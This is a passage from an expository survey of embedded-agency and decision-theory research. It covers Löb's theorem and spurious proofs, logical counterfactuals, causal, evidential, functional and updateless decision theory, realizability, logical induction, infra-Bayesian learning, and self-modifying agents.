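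If the agent has a little doubt about what it will do, the fraction is defined, but the answer can still be unreasonable. In their example, an agent almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Suppose the left path is worth 5 and the right path 10, but a damaged agent goes on to lose 100. Given that it goes right, the agent expects 10 − 100 = −90, so it goes left. Undamaged, it would have gained 10 by going right, but because it expects to go left, it treats going right as evidence of damage.

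### The five-and-ten problem

A more serious problem arises for agents that reason by proof. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate it with a choice between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. The agent wants as much money as possible and knows the code of two programs, the universe U() and itself, A():

- **U():** If A() = 5, return 5. If A() = 10, return 10.
- **A():** Search, up to some length, for a proof of a sentence of the form "if A() = 5 then U() = x, and if A() = 10 then U() = y", where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10. On finding one with x greater than y, return 5. If the search ends without one, return 10.

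If the search is long enough, the agent takes the five, although one would expect the search to fail and the agent to take the ten.

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to formal systems such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, in which one can code statements about proofs as statements about numbers. Write □P for "P has a proof". According to Löb's theorem, if the system proves that □P implies P, then it proves P itself. In symbols,

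□(□P → P) → □P

An article in the review Inference explains why Löb's theorem is surprising. If the axioms are sound, everything provable is true, so "□P → P" is true for every sentence P. Yet the system can prove "□P → P" only if it can prove P itself.

The proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". Suppose L has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it proves that L is provable, and from these two facts it proves P. So if L is provable, P is provable. By assumption, if P is provable, then P. Together, these give "if L is provable, then P", which is equivalent to L. The system has proved L, so L is provable, and P follows.

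To apply the theorem to the two bills, let P be the sentence "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0".

1. Suppose P has a proof. The agent's search then turns up a proof with x greater than y, and the agent returns 5.
2. The universe returns 5 too, so the first half of P is true.
3. Since A() = 5, the statement "A() = 10" is false. In formal logic, "if X then Y" is true whenever X is false, so the second half of P is also true.
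4. Therefore, if P has a proof, P is true. This reasoning uses only the code of the two programs, so the system can carry it out and prove □P → P.
5. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P.
6. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

The agent's reasoning is logically valid. Because the agent takes the five, "if it takes the ten, it gets 0" and "if it takes the ten, it gets 10" are both true and provable. Only the second describes how the money depends on the choice, but the logic does not distinguish between them. Demski and Garrabrant call a proof of a sentence like the first "spurious".

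Searching longer for proofs does not help, because an agent that gives up early misses the spurious proof and takes the ten by default, while one that keeps searching finds it and takes the five. Experience does not correct the error either, because the agent never takes the ten and so never sees what it is worth.

The example is slightly contrived, since the agent's code treats the two bills differently. An agent that treated them alike would look for any proof of what each action leads to, then take the better action. If it looks at short proofs first, it takes the ten, because there is a short proof from the universe's code that the five yields 5 and the ten yields 10. But if the universe's code is rewritten to run a long, irrelevant calculation before paying the same amounts, a proof that works through the code has to follow that calculation, while a spurious proof can bypass it and may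 be shorter.

Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, worked out how search order affects an agent that knows the order and can consult a device that decides whether any given sentence is provable. Suppose the agent first checks whether taking the five yields 5 and whether taking the ten yields 0, and keeps the first provable answer for each action. If it were provable that the agent does not take the ten, "taking the ten yields 0" would also be provable, and the agent would take the five. By Löb's theorem, it does take the five. If it first checks whether taking the ten yields 10, it takes the ten.

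### Exploring at random

A common remedy in machine learning is to make the agent try each action occasionally. It then has experience of taking the ten, and no action has probability 0. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, because it could then treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing from them about other occasions. One way to ensure this is to have the agent take a different action whenever it becomes too sure of which one it will take.

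This works for the two bills if the agent faces the choice many times, but it fails where an action has different consequences when it is out of character. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone applying to be a security guard, interviewed by an excellent judge of character. Stealing on a random impulse might benefit the applicant, because the interviewer could not have foreseen it, but the interviewer would notice a settled habit of stealing and reject the applicant. An agent that learned about theft only from its random impulses would therefore overestimate its value. *An environment for studying counterfactuals* identifies the same weakness in problems with predictors that can't tell when the agent is exploring.

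### Doing what one has proved one will not do

Another remedy is to make spurious proofs impossible. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, describes an agent that follows three steps, again with a device that decides what is provable:

1. If there is a proof that the agent will not do some action, do that action at once.
2. Otherwise, for each action, find a utility that provably follows from it.
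3. Take the action with the highest utility.

Benson-Tilsen credits the first step, "playing chicken with the universe", to Vladimir Nesov. It works because a spurious proof requires the agent to rule out one of its own actions. The agent can prove from the universe's code that taking the ten yields 10. If it could also prove that taking the ten yields 0, it could conclude that it does not take the ten. The first step would then make it take the ten, so the proof system would have proved a falsehood. This cannot happen if the system's axioms are sound, so the only provable value for taking the ten is 10.

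The drawback of playing chicken is that the agent deliberately keeps itself ignorant of its own choice. Benson-Tilsen doubts that this is satisfactory and notes that an agent able to edit its code might delete the rule. But Benson-Tilsen also proves that agents of this simple type have no real alternative, because the only search order that guarantees the best action has the same effect as playing chicken. That order first checks, for every action, whether it yields the best outcome of all.

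*Troll Bridge*, an essay presenting results by Sam Eisenstat, describes a case where the chicken rule itself causes the trouble. An agent can cross a bridge, for a utility of 10, or stay put, for a utility of 0. Its probabilities respect logic, so it is certain of whatever it can prove. If it gives crossing a probability of 0, it crosses at once, which is the chicken rule in terms of probabilities. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected utility and stays put if they tie. A troll blows up the bridge, for a utility of −10, if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

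Now suppose it is provable that crossing leads to −10. The agent is then certain of this, so it prefers to stay put and could cross only because of the chicken rule. If it did cross, the troll would blow up the bridge, and crossing would lead to −10. This shows that if the claim is provable, it is true, so by Löb's theorem it is provable. The agent therefore stays put, certain that the bridge would have blown up if it had crossed.

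This certainty is hard to defend. The agent cannot be sure that its own logic is consistent, so some doubt about the bridge is reasonable, but it ought to weigh the risk. Instead, it would refuse to cross even if the payoff from an explosion were only −0.000001. Random exploration does not help if the troll also counts exploring as a bad reason. A learning agent may even cross safely many times, gaining 10 each time, then find the proof and never cross again.

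One reader thought the reasoning was sane because an agent that crosses must have proved itself consistent, which only an inconsistent reasoner can do. The reply compares this with chess, where a player has to work out what a move leads to before calling it insane. Someone who starts from "I would have to be mad to play that" may avoid a good move only because they always avoid it.

The same kind of argument refutes the idea that the shorter of two proofs shows an action's real consequences. *A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* describes an agent with two possible actions. Action 1 yields 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and action 2 yields 5. The agent takes action 1 only if it can prove that this yields 10. Such a proof would let Peano arithmetic prove its own consistency, which is possible only if it is inconsistent,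 by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. So if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0. This argument is short and valid, and the agent takes action 2. But mathematicians have every reason to think arithmetic is consistent, in which case action 1 would have yielded 10.

### Cutting the causal link

All these agents treat "I do this" as one more piece of information and infer what follows from it. Causal decision theory instead represents the world as a causal graph, removes every arrow that leads into the action, sets the action directly and works out the effects. Setting the action to "take the ten" yields 10, whatever the agent knows about its own habits. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* describes this as an easy way across the troll's bridge too, provided that the agent has some notion of what depends on its action.

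That proviso matters for an embedded agent. Soares and Fallenstein object that a detailed description of the world contains transistors or neurons but no single node for "the agent's action". A theorist can use a coarser description that has such a node, but it may leave out something that the choice depends on. For example, some choices might take so much computation that the agent overheats.

Even with a suitable graph, cutting the link gives disputed results when something else in the world resembles the agent. The standard example is Newcomb's problem. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) uses a version with a predictor who has been right 99% of the time. The agent can take an opaque box alone, or take both it and a transparent box containing $1,000. The opaque box contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the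 agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise.

The best argument for causal decision theory is that the prediction is already in the past. If q is the probability that the million is there, taking one box is worth 1,000,000q dollars on average and taking both is worth 1,000,000q + 1,000 dollars, so taking both is better for every q.

Evidential decision theory uses conditional probabilities instead. Given that the agent takes one box, the million is there with probability 0.99, so taking one box has an expected value of $990,000. Given that it takes both, the million is there with probability 0.01, so taking both has an expected value of $11,000. The strongest argument for this theory is that agents who follow it nearly always leave with a million, while agents who follow causal decision theory almost never do.

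A prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy has the same structure. Two agents who cannot communicate must each cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. If the copy cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting 2p + 1, so under causal decision theory both copies defect and each gets 1. But the copies run the same program, so they cannot choose differently, and an agent that takes this into account cooperates and gets 2. Cooperating can also be better against an imperfect copy. If the opponent makes the same choice as the agent nine times in ten, cooperating is worth 0.9 · 2 = 1.8 and defecting 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · 3 = 1.2.

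Random exploration would mislead the agent here. If it randomly cooperates while its copy defects as usual, it gets 0 and concludes that cooperating is worse than defecting. To avoid this, the copies would have to explore at the same moments, which a commenter on Slepnev's essay considers unrealistic.

These situations are rare for people but may be common for software. MacDermott and colleagues note that others can duplicate or inspect an AI system's code.

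Evidential reasoning can also be exploited. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent with investments in a company that has a 0.4% chance of a scandal, which would cost the agent $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the agent perfectly finds out whether there is a scandal. The researcher then explains the arrangement and demands $100 million, but only if there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. Once the demand arrives, paying is evidence that there is no scandal, so the evidential agent pays, even though paying does nothing to prevent one. The evidential agent loses 0.996 · 100 + 0.004 · 150 = $100.2 million on average, while an agent that refuses, as a causal agent does, loses only 0.004 · 150 = $0.6 million.

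### Choosing for every copy at once

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes a theory meant to combine the advantages of causal and evidential decision theory. The agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. A copy of the agent computes the same function, and a good predictor in effect does too. So if the agent cooperates, its copy also cooperates, and if the agent takes one box, the predictor has put the million in it. Whether the scandal happens does not depend on the function's output, so the agent refuses the researcher's demand.

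MacDermott and colleagues show that the theory makes two separate changes to causal decision theory. First, the agent is *updateless*, meaning that it chooses a whole policy as it would have done before seeing anything, and does not revise this choice in light of what it later sees. Second, the theory treats a change to the agent's policy as also changing the policy of everything that runs the same program, even without any physical influence between them.

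| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Newcomb with both boxes transparent | Prisoner's dilemma against a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Causal | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| Updateless evidential | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless causal | one box | one box | defect |
| Functional | one box | one box | cooperate |

The middle problem isolates the first change. The agent can see whether the million is there, and the predictor has put it there if the agent would take only one box on seeing it. An agent that sees the million gains $1,000 by taking both boxes, and both ordinary theories recommend doing so. But agents who would take both seldom see the million, and they average $11,000, compared with $990,010 for agents who would take only the million. The predictor's rule has to specify what the agent would do on seeing the million. If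 the predictor instead had to forecast what the agent will actually do, an agent could make every forecast false by taking one box only when the million is missing.

Being updateless can also help when no one has unusual powers of prediction. In a game that Demski and Garrabrant describe, Alice draws a card that is high or low with equal probability, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that it is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. With a low card, she seems to do best by showing it and losing nothing. But if she always does this, Bob can infer a high card whenever she hides one, so she loses a dollar on each high card and 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, even when it is low, Bob learns nothing from her hiding it, so he says ½ every time and she loses 25 cents.

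The second change matters when an agent faces a copy of itself, but nobody has yet stated it precisely. A researcher could find out what an ordinary action causes by assigning actions at random to similar agents. MacDermott and colleagues point out that no known experiment, even in principle, would show what would happen if every instance of a program gave an output other than its actual one. They suggest that updateless evidential theory is probably an adequate substitute, because the two theories seem to differ only on problems that some philosophers consider badly posed. But an agent that conditions on its own policy may again be conditioning on something it knows to be false, which would bring back the 0/0 problem.

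*Updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, combines the same two ideas. Soares and Fallenstein describe a proof-based version, which goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and adopts the first policy that provably leads to the outcome under consideration. This agrees with Benson-Tilsen's result about search order. The theorist also doesn't have to find the agent's copies in the world, since any proof about the outcome must account for them.

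An agent that uses updateless reasoning can still lose to a weaker reasoner. Suppose an agent and a human each write a whole number from 0 to 10, and each receives their own number in dollars if the total is at most 10. The human knows that the agent can predict people and writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1. Updateless reasoning also assumes that the agent's earlier self could foresee every situation, but a real agent keeps thinking of new possibilities.

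### What an account of logical counterfactuals would have to deliver

A *logical counterfactual* is a claim about what would follow if a program gave an output that it does not give. An adequate account would have to assign sensible consequences to such outputs even when the agent can prove that they won't occur. In the five-and-ten problem, the account would have to assign a value of 10 to taking the ten, without hiding from the agent what it will choose.

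The account would also have to determine what changes along with the agent's output. The output of an exact copy should change, even if the copy's program is in another language. Soares and Fallenstein ask about an opponent that mirrors the agent 80% of the time and one that has only a rough model of it. Other things should stay fixed, including the consistency of arithmetic, which the agents in Eisenstat's examples seem to treat as dependent on their choice. The agent would also have to be able to learn these dependencies from inside the world.

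Löb's theorem helps in one limited case, where two programs must each decide whether to cooperate. A program that cooperates only with opponents whose code is identical to its own will defect if the code is formatted differently. Levine describes a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Let P be "both FairBots cooperate". If P has a proof, each FairBot finds the proof it needs and cooperates, so P is true. By Löb's theorem, P is therefore provable. The argument has the same form as the one that made the agent take the five, but here it leads both players to the better outcome. It establishes what the two programs will do without establishing what either would have caused by defecting.

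Some researchers try to avoid supposing that a program gives an output it doesn't give. *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* objects that functional decision theory still does this, because it assumes f(x) = b when f(x) is a. *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* considers letting the source code depend on the policy, so that an agent that took the ten would have been a different program. This removes the contradiction and resembles how people evaluate decision problems from outside, by imagining different agents in the same position. Demski and Garrabrant warn that anyone who imagines this has already done most of the work of solving the problem, by dividing the world into an agent and a place for the agent to occupy.

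Recent proposals address parts of the problem. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies several versions of updateless decision theory and asks when an agent that maximises expected utility would keep its properties over time. Chakraborty, Pym and Caulfield (2026) define an agent as able to have done otherwise when there is a sequence of basic interventions that it could carry out, given its observations and resources. By this standard, a robot with both bills in reach could take the ten even if its program makes it take the five. The definition helps answer a question that Soares and Fallenstein set aside, which is what actions an agent has to choose from. Because it is an account of causes and actions, it does not settle what a distant copy would do if the robot's program returned a different answer.

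## How can an agent reason about a world larger than itself?

To compare its options, an agent needs beliefs about what each would lead to. The agent in the corridor of four squares could form good beliefs because its list of possible worlds included the true one. Realizability is the assumption that the true world is among the agent's hypotheses, with a prior probability above zero. Most guarantees for Bayesian agents depend on this assumption, but an embedded agent can seldom count on it.

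### A fair coin and two wrong hypotheses

Suppose an agent watches someone toss a fair coin, but considers only two hypotheses: that the probability of heads is 1/3, or that it is 2/3. It starts with equal confidence in both. Heads is twice as likely under the second hypothesis, so each head doubles the odds in favour of 2/3 and each tail halves them:

odds of 2/3 against 1/3 = 2^(heads − tails)

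With a fair coin, the difference between the number of heads and the number of tails wanders at random and keeps returning to every whole number, including zero. At ten more heads than tails, the agent gives odds of 1,024 to 1 for the hypothesis that the probability of heads is 2/3. At ten more tails than heads, it gives the same odds for 1/3. These swings grow wider over time. The probability that the agent gives odds of at least 1,000 to 1 for one of its two false hypotheses is 0.37 after 100 tosses and 0.93 after 10,000. The agent ends up nearly certain of one false hypothesis most of the time, and occasionally switches to the other.

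One Bayesian guarantee still holds when the world is larger than the agent. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models*, part of Demski and Garrabrant's survey, compares hypotheses to experts whom the agent trusts to different degrees. The agent's total surprise at its observations, measured in bits, exceeds any expert's by at most −log₂ of that expert's prior probability. For an expert with a prior of ½, the limit is 1 bit, however many observations the agent makes.

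But nearly matching the better of two bad experts does not make the agent's predictions good. Over 1,000 tosses, someone who knew the coin was fair would accumulate 1,000 bits of surprise, and this agent accumulates about 73 more on average. While it is nearly certain of 2/3, it will also make bad bets, such as paying 66 cents for a ticket worth 50. MIRI adds that without realizability an agent may also misjudge hidden variables and fail to identify causes.

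The coin problem is easy to fix. If the agent gives the hypothesis "½" a prior of one in a million, that hypothesis will usually overtake both rivals within a few hundred tosses. Nobody can do the same for the physical world. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) argue that any family of hypotheses that included an exact description of physical law would be intractably large, because the world's computational complexity far exceeds the agent's. Other agents add to the difficulty. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) describe two players who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to a certain class. If the strategy that does well against everything in the class lies outside it, as it may, the players can't both be right. This is the grain of truth problem, which reflective oracles address.

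### Can a part contain a model of the whole?

A common explanation for why realizability fails is that the world is larger than the agent. A fully detailed model of the world would have to include a fully detailed model of the agent, but MIRI writes, "An agent can't fit inside its own head."

An agent cannot record every detail of its world if its memory has fewer possible states than the world does. For example, a ten-bit memory has 1,024 possible states and an eleven-bit world has 2,048, so some different states of the world must leave the memory in the same state.

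The counting argument doesn't apply if the world is regular enough to have a short description. For example, the rules of the Game of Life and the positions of five live cells determine everything that will ever happen on an endless grid with only one glider.

Including oneself in the description need not cause an infinite regress either. Programmers have written many programs that print their own complete text without reading it from anywhere. The trick is to use the same words twice, once as an instruction and once as material for the instruction to work on:

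Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

An instruction can be written so that anyone who follows it writes out the whole instruction again. A program can produce its own text in the same way and then reason about it, so an agent can hold a complete description of its own program and of a world in which that program runs.

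Working out what such a description implies is much harder. An agent that tries to predict its next move by simulating itself in full will simulate itself simulating itself and never finish. Some predictions fail however much memory the agent has. MIRI imagines someone mapping a road that is still under construction, when the builders will see the map and deliberately build the road to contradict it, so a map of any size would be wrong.

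The slogan is therefore too strong. As MIRI also says, an agent smaller than the world might know the true physics and the initial conditions but still be able to work out their consequences only roughly.

### An agent simulated by its world

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) makes the agent's limits part of its definition. The agent is an automaton in a finite region of a world that, like the Game of Life, can simulate any algorithm. Its capacity is therefore finite, and although enlarging the agent raises that capacity, there are always patterns of behaviour it cannot produce. In ordinary machine learning, by contrast, a big enough agent can outgrow its environment unless the researchers restrict it.

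The paper then proposes a goal for such an agent, which it calls interactivity:

interactivity = K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour | past behaviour)

K(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x, and K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y. An agent that always outputs 0 has almost no interactivity, because its future is simple to begin with. An agent that copies coin tosses also has almost none, because its past doesn't help predict its future. The main theorem gives upper and lower limits on the highest interactivity an agent can reach, and both limits depend on the agent's capacity.

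The paper speculates that interactivity measures the ability to keep adapting. A tape recorder that has recorded 1,000 random bits and plays them back over and over seems to be a counterexample. No short program can produce the next 1,000 bits from scratch, but a very short one can copy them from the past bits, so the recorder scores nearly 1,000 on interactivity even though it learns nothing.

The version used in the experiments avoids this problem. Since nobody can compute K in general, the researchers compared two predictors of the agent's behaviour, one frozen at the present and one that keeps learning. The score is how much learning reduces the squared errors. An agent whose predictor stops learning scores zero, so the paper's second theorem, that an agent which stops learning is suboptimal, follows almost directly from the definition.

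In the experiments, the agents observed only their own actions. Agents controlled by deep linear networks sustained their interactivity by producing slowly changing waves, which a linear predictor could follow only if it kept learning. Widening these networks helped a little, and deepening them helped a lot. With a standard nonlinear network, interactivity collapsed and the actions had no predictable structure. Because these agents had nothing outside themselves to predict, the results are better evidence about learning algorithms than about how to form beliefs about a larger world.

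### Putting prices on unproved sentences

An agent that knows the laws of its world but not all their consequences has logical uncertainty. Standard Bayesian theory cannot represent this uncertainty, because it assigns probability 1 to every logical truth. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) gives the example of the 87,653rd digit of π. If that digit is a 7, a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2, without calculating anything.

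MIRI explains why an agent can't just start with rough probabilities and update them whenever someone proves a theorem. No computable set of probabilities is consistent with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich theory, so an agent that starts with a computable prior has no correct hypothesis. Its beliefs swing back and forth like those of the agent watching the coin.

Garrabrant and colleagues instead treat probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 0.3. Each day the reasoner publishes its prices, and a slow deductive process adds to a list of proved theorems. On day n, for example, the list might contain every sentence with a proof of at most n characters.

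Traders buy and sell at these prices. A trader is a strategy computable in polynomial time, meaning that the time it takes on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Its possible gains and losses each day are those under any assignment of true and false that fits the theorems proved so far. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trader exploits the market.

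Suppose the market keeps pricing "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents as n grows. A trader can sell one share, wait until the digit is known, and then sell the next. It receives 30 cents for each share and pays out a dollar about one time in ten, for an average profit of 20 cents. By choosing its stakes carefully, it can make unbounded profits while risking only a bounded loss. A logical inductor must therefore bring these prices to about 10 cents, as long as no quick method predicts the digits.

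The market can also price sentences about itself. One such sentence is true if and only if its own price today is below 50 cents. Buyers profit at any price below 50 cents, because the sentence is then true, and sellers profit at any other price, because it is then false. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each trader's orders to change continuously with the price. A trader who buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 must then neither buy nor sell at some price in between, and the market can settle at that price.

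They derive many other properties from the criterion and give an algorithm that meets it. The prices become logically consistent in the limit, and they fit many patterns long before anyone proves the individual cases. The reasoner also learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones. Levine suggests using such prices in games between programs, where an agent could estimate how likely its opponent is to cooperate before finding a proof either way.

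Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm is extremely slow, and it doesn't choose actions or decide what to think about. Its guarantees hold only in the limit, with poor bounds on how soon the prices become reasonable. Since only unlimited profits count as exploitation, a finite number of mistakes doesn't disqualify an algorithm. Someone could replace the prices of the first trillion days with nonsense, and the result would still be a logical inductor.

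The method avoids the assumption that misled the coin watcher, because its traders don't need a complete theory of the world. A trader that uses only the frequency of 7 among the digits of π can correct errors about that frequency.

### Choosing by the worst case

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, in which an agent chooses actions using incomplete hypotheses. For each action, an infra-Bayesian hypothesis gives a convex set of probability distributions over outcomes, whereas an ordinary hypothesis gives a single distribution. Convex means that the set also contains every mixture of its members. The agent assigns no probabilities to the members of the set. It values each action by its lowest expected reward under any distribution in the set, and picks the action with the highest value.

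For the coin, a hypothesis might be that the probability of heads is always between 0.4 and 0.6 but may change from toss to toss. A fair coin fits this hypothesis, and so does a coin that somebody secretly swaps between tosses. An agent with this hypothesis will pay up to 40 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar on heads, so it avoids the coin watcher's mistake of paying 66 cents.

This weakens realizability without removing it, because whatever the hypothesis does claim must still be true. Appel and Kosoy give the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities may describe its own movements and the objects it handles fairly well, but only a set of distributions can describe the behaviour of the people around it. Those people may also change their behaviour in response to what the robot did earlier.

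When the agent doesn't know which hypothesis is true, it has to learn. The standard setting is a bandit problem, named after slot machines, in which an agent repeatedly chooses an "arm" and sees an outcome. In the robust version, an adversary picks each outcome's distribution from the set that the true hypothesis allows. The agent's regret after T rounds is

regret = T · V* − expected total reward

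where V* is the best worst-case reward per round for someone who knows the true hypothesis. If regret grows in proportion to √T, the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero, and a hundred times as many rounds make it ten times smaller.

Comparing the agent only with the worst case is a more demanding standard than it sounds, because several hypotheses can be true at once. Appel and Kosoy point out that a learner with low regret on all of them does about as well as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees. If the agent also considers the hypothesis "exactly ½" and the coin is fair, it will learn to pay nearly 50 cents for the ticket.

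Kosoy proved the first regret bounds of this kind in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024). Appel and Kosoy improved them and extended the theory to tasks with many steps, but their algorithms take too long to run. Kosoy and Pathak have since found a learner that runs in polynomial time, with regret of √T up to logarithmic factors. It covers problems where the reward is linear and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating the chosen arm to the average outcome.

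A simpler learner from the same paper, with regret of about T^(2/3), works as follows:

1. Keep a region of the combinations of arm and average outcome that seem possible so far. It starts out very small.
2. Choose the arm whose worst outcome within this region is best. If the region contains no outcome at all for some arm, try that arm.
3. Play the arm for a block of about T^(2/3) rounds and average the results.
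4. If the average falls outside the region, enlarge the region to include it.

For a million rounds, this means a hundred blocks of 10,000. The agent starts out optimistic, because a small region leaves out most of what could go wrong, and each unexpectedly bad result makes it more cautious. It may never discover everything the adversary can do, but it loses nothing from possibilities the adversary never uses. Kosoy and Pathak also show that several slight generalisations of the problem are NP-hard, so they probably have no efficient algorithms.

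*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes the first working infra-Bayesian agent, built for small problems in which the state does not change. In one experiment, agents chose between two arms, one of which gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In "risky" worlds, the better arm also had a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The Bayesian agents assigned a probability to being in a risky world, but the infra-Bayesian agent did not.

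| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Median regret |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian expecting 99% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian expecting 1% | 609.6 |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian expecting 1% | 0.4 |

Worst-case choice protected the agent from a very bad prior, but in mostly safe worlds it led to about a hundred times as much regret as Bayesian choice. The Bayesian agent did so poorly only because its prior was badly wrong. The reported regrets imply that the trap sprang about once in a hundred pulls, which lowers the better arm's expected reward by 10 per pull in a risky world. Without the trap, that arm yields only 0.4 more per pull, so a Bayesian agent that gave risky worlds a probability of just over 4% would also have avoided it.

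In Newcomb's problem, with prizes of $10 and $1, the agent also chose correctly, taking one box whenever the predictor was right more than 55% of the time. The researchers had told it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their regret bounds are still linear in the number of rounds, so the average shortfall per round need not shrink.

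### Which computations does the universe run?

All these learners have a fixed list of arms and a fixed channel for outcomes, so they are still Cartesian. Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* tries to remove the division between agent and environment. The laws of physics are stated without reference to an observer, so a Cartesian agent that wants to use them needs an additional *bridge rule* that translates physical states into observations, such as the pixels of its camera. These rules can be complicated, and they give the observer too much importance. For example, the hypothesis that the laws of physics change when every pixel goes black is simple in terms of pixels, so the agent has to take it seriously, even though covering a camera is no reason to doubt the laws of physics.

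A physicalist hypothesis is a joint belief about the state of the physical universe and the outputs of programs. An operation called the *bridge transform* determines from this belief which computations the universe runs. Roughly, the universe runs a program if a different output would have required a different physical state.

Suppose an agent doesn't know whether a certain program outputs 0 or 1. On one hypothesis, a lamp is on if the output is 1 and off if it is 0. The universe must then be running the program, because the lamp reveals its output. On another hypothesis, the lamp is on whatever the output, so the universe need not be running the program. The agent can locate itself in the same way, by working out which inputs the universe runs the agent's own source code on. It counts a memory as real if the universe ran its code at every earlier step of that memory.

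This works only if the agent represents its uncertainty about the program as a set of possibilities. If it uses ordinary probabilities instead, the bridge transform implies that more or less every program is always running.

The theory makes the strong assumptions that the agent has access to its own source code and to a computer, and that its goals concern computations rather than physical states as such. The published version covers only finite sets of programs and states. Kosoy and Appel established the theory's basic mathematical properties but no regret bounds, and a year later Kosoy reported little progress on its open problems.

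Kosoy considers the *monotonicity principle* the theory's most vulnerable point. Under this principle, the agent must never prefer that the universe run fewer computations. For example, an agent that cares only about seeing a red room and seeing a green room must rank seeing neither as the worst case and seeing both as the best. The destruction of the universe is therefore always the worst possible outcome, and adding a separate world can never make things worse, whatever happens in it.

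The principle exists because the bridge transform can show that the universe must run a program, but can never rule out that it runs others too. An agent that wanted to prevent a computation would have to assume, in the worst case, that it was happening anyway, and so could never see any benefit in preventing it.

But many people would rather have no world than one containing only torture, and most can imagine fates worse than death. A theory that cannot represent these preferences does not cover agents in general. Kosoy accepts that the conflict is serious and says every known solution involves "biting a strange philosophical bullet".

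### When the goal's concepts disappear

An agent that learns about a larger world may replace the concepts in which its goal is stated. Suppose an agent in the Game of Life wants as many gliders as possible, and at first believes that gliders are basic objects. It then discovers that the real rules involve only live and dead cells. Its new model makes better predictions but contains no gliders to count, a problem researchers call an *ontological crisis*. The agent can look for arrangements of cells that behave like gliders, but it must then decide whether to count a glider that is damaged or about to hit something.

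*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* avoids one form of the problem by stating every goal in terms of computations, which stay the same when the agent revises its theory of physics. An agent that wants diamonds would want the universe to run computations that simulate them under the physics its designers used to define diamonds. But if that physics turns out to be slightly wrong, the universe may not run exactly those computations, and someone would have to specify how close a match is required.

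Another approach is to look for concepts that any good model must share. Levine describes Wentworth and Lorell's work on "natural latents", which gives conditions that guarantee that the hidden variables of two models can be translated into each other. The bias of a coin is a simple example of a natural latent. You can learn it from any large enough sample of tosses, and once you know it, seeing some tosses doesn't help you predict the others. But the result applies to models that make the same predictions, whereas an ontological crisis usually begins because the new model predicts better than the old one.

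People often come through such changes without much trouble. As MIRI observes, they value things at the level of tables, chairs and other people, so physicists can revise their account of matter without affecting those values. It is harder to say what should happen when people's everyday picture of the world changes. For example, someone who has spent years trying to please a river spirit, and then stops believing in spirits, can't restate that goal in terms of facts about water.

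## What goes wrong when an agent can change itself or build its successor?

An embedded agent stores its beliefs, goals and methods of reasoning in physical parts, such as memory chips or neurons. Anything that can reach those parts can change them, including the agent itself. For example, changing one sign in the code of Flint's robot would make it carry its ball uphill instead of down. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) goes further and describes an agent that its environment computes and can modify.

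For an agent that can change itself, keeping its goals is much the same problem as building a successor that shares them. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the future self of Emmy, their example of an embedded agent, is just another part of her environment.

### Trusting a reasoner one cannot predict

A successor is most useful if it can work out things that its builder can't, but then the builder can't predict exactly what it will do. MIRI's *New report* (2015) explains that an agent that could predict a smarter successor in detail would already be as smart. *Vingean reflection*, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, means reasoning about an agent under this limit. The reference article *Vingean reflection* gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers could not foresee its moves, but they knew how it searched, so they had good reason to believe that it would try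 to win.

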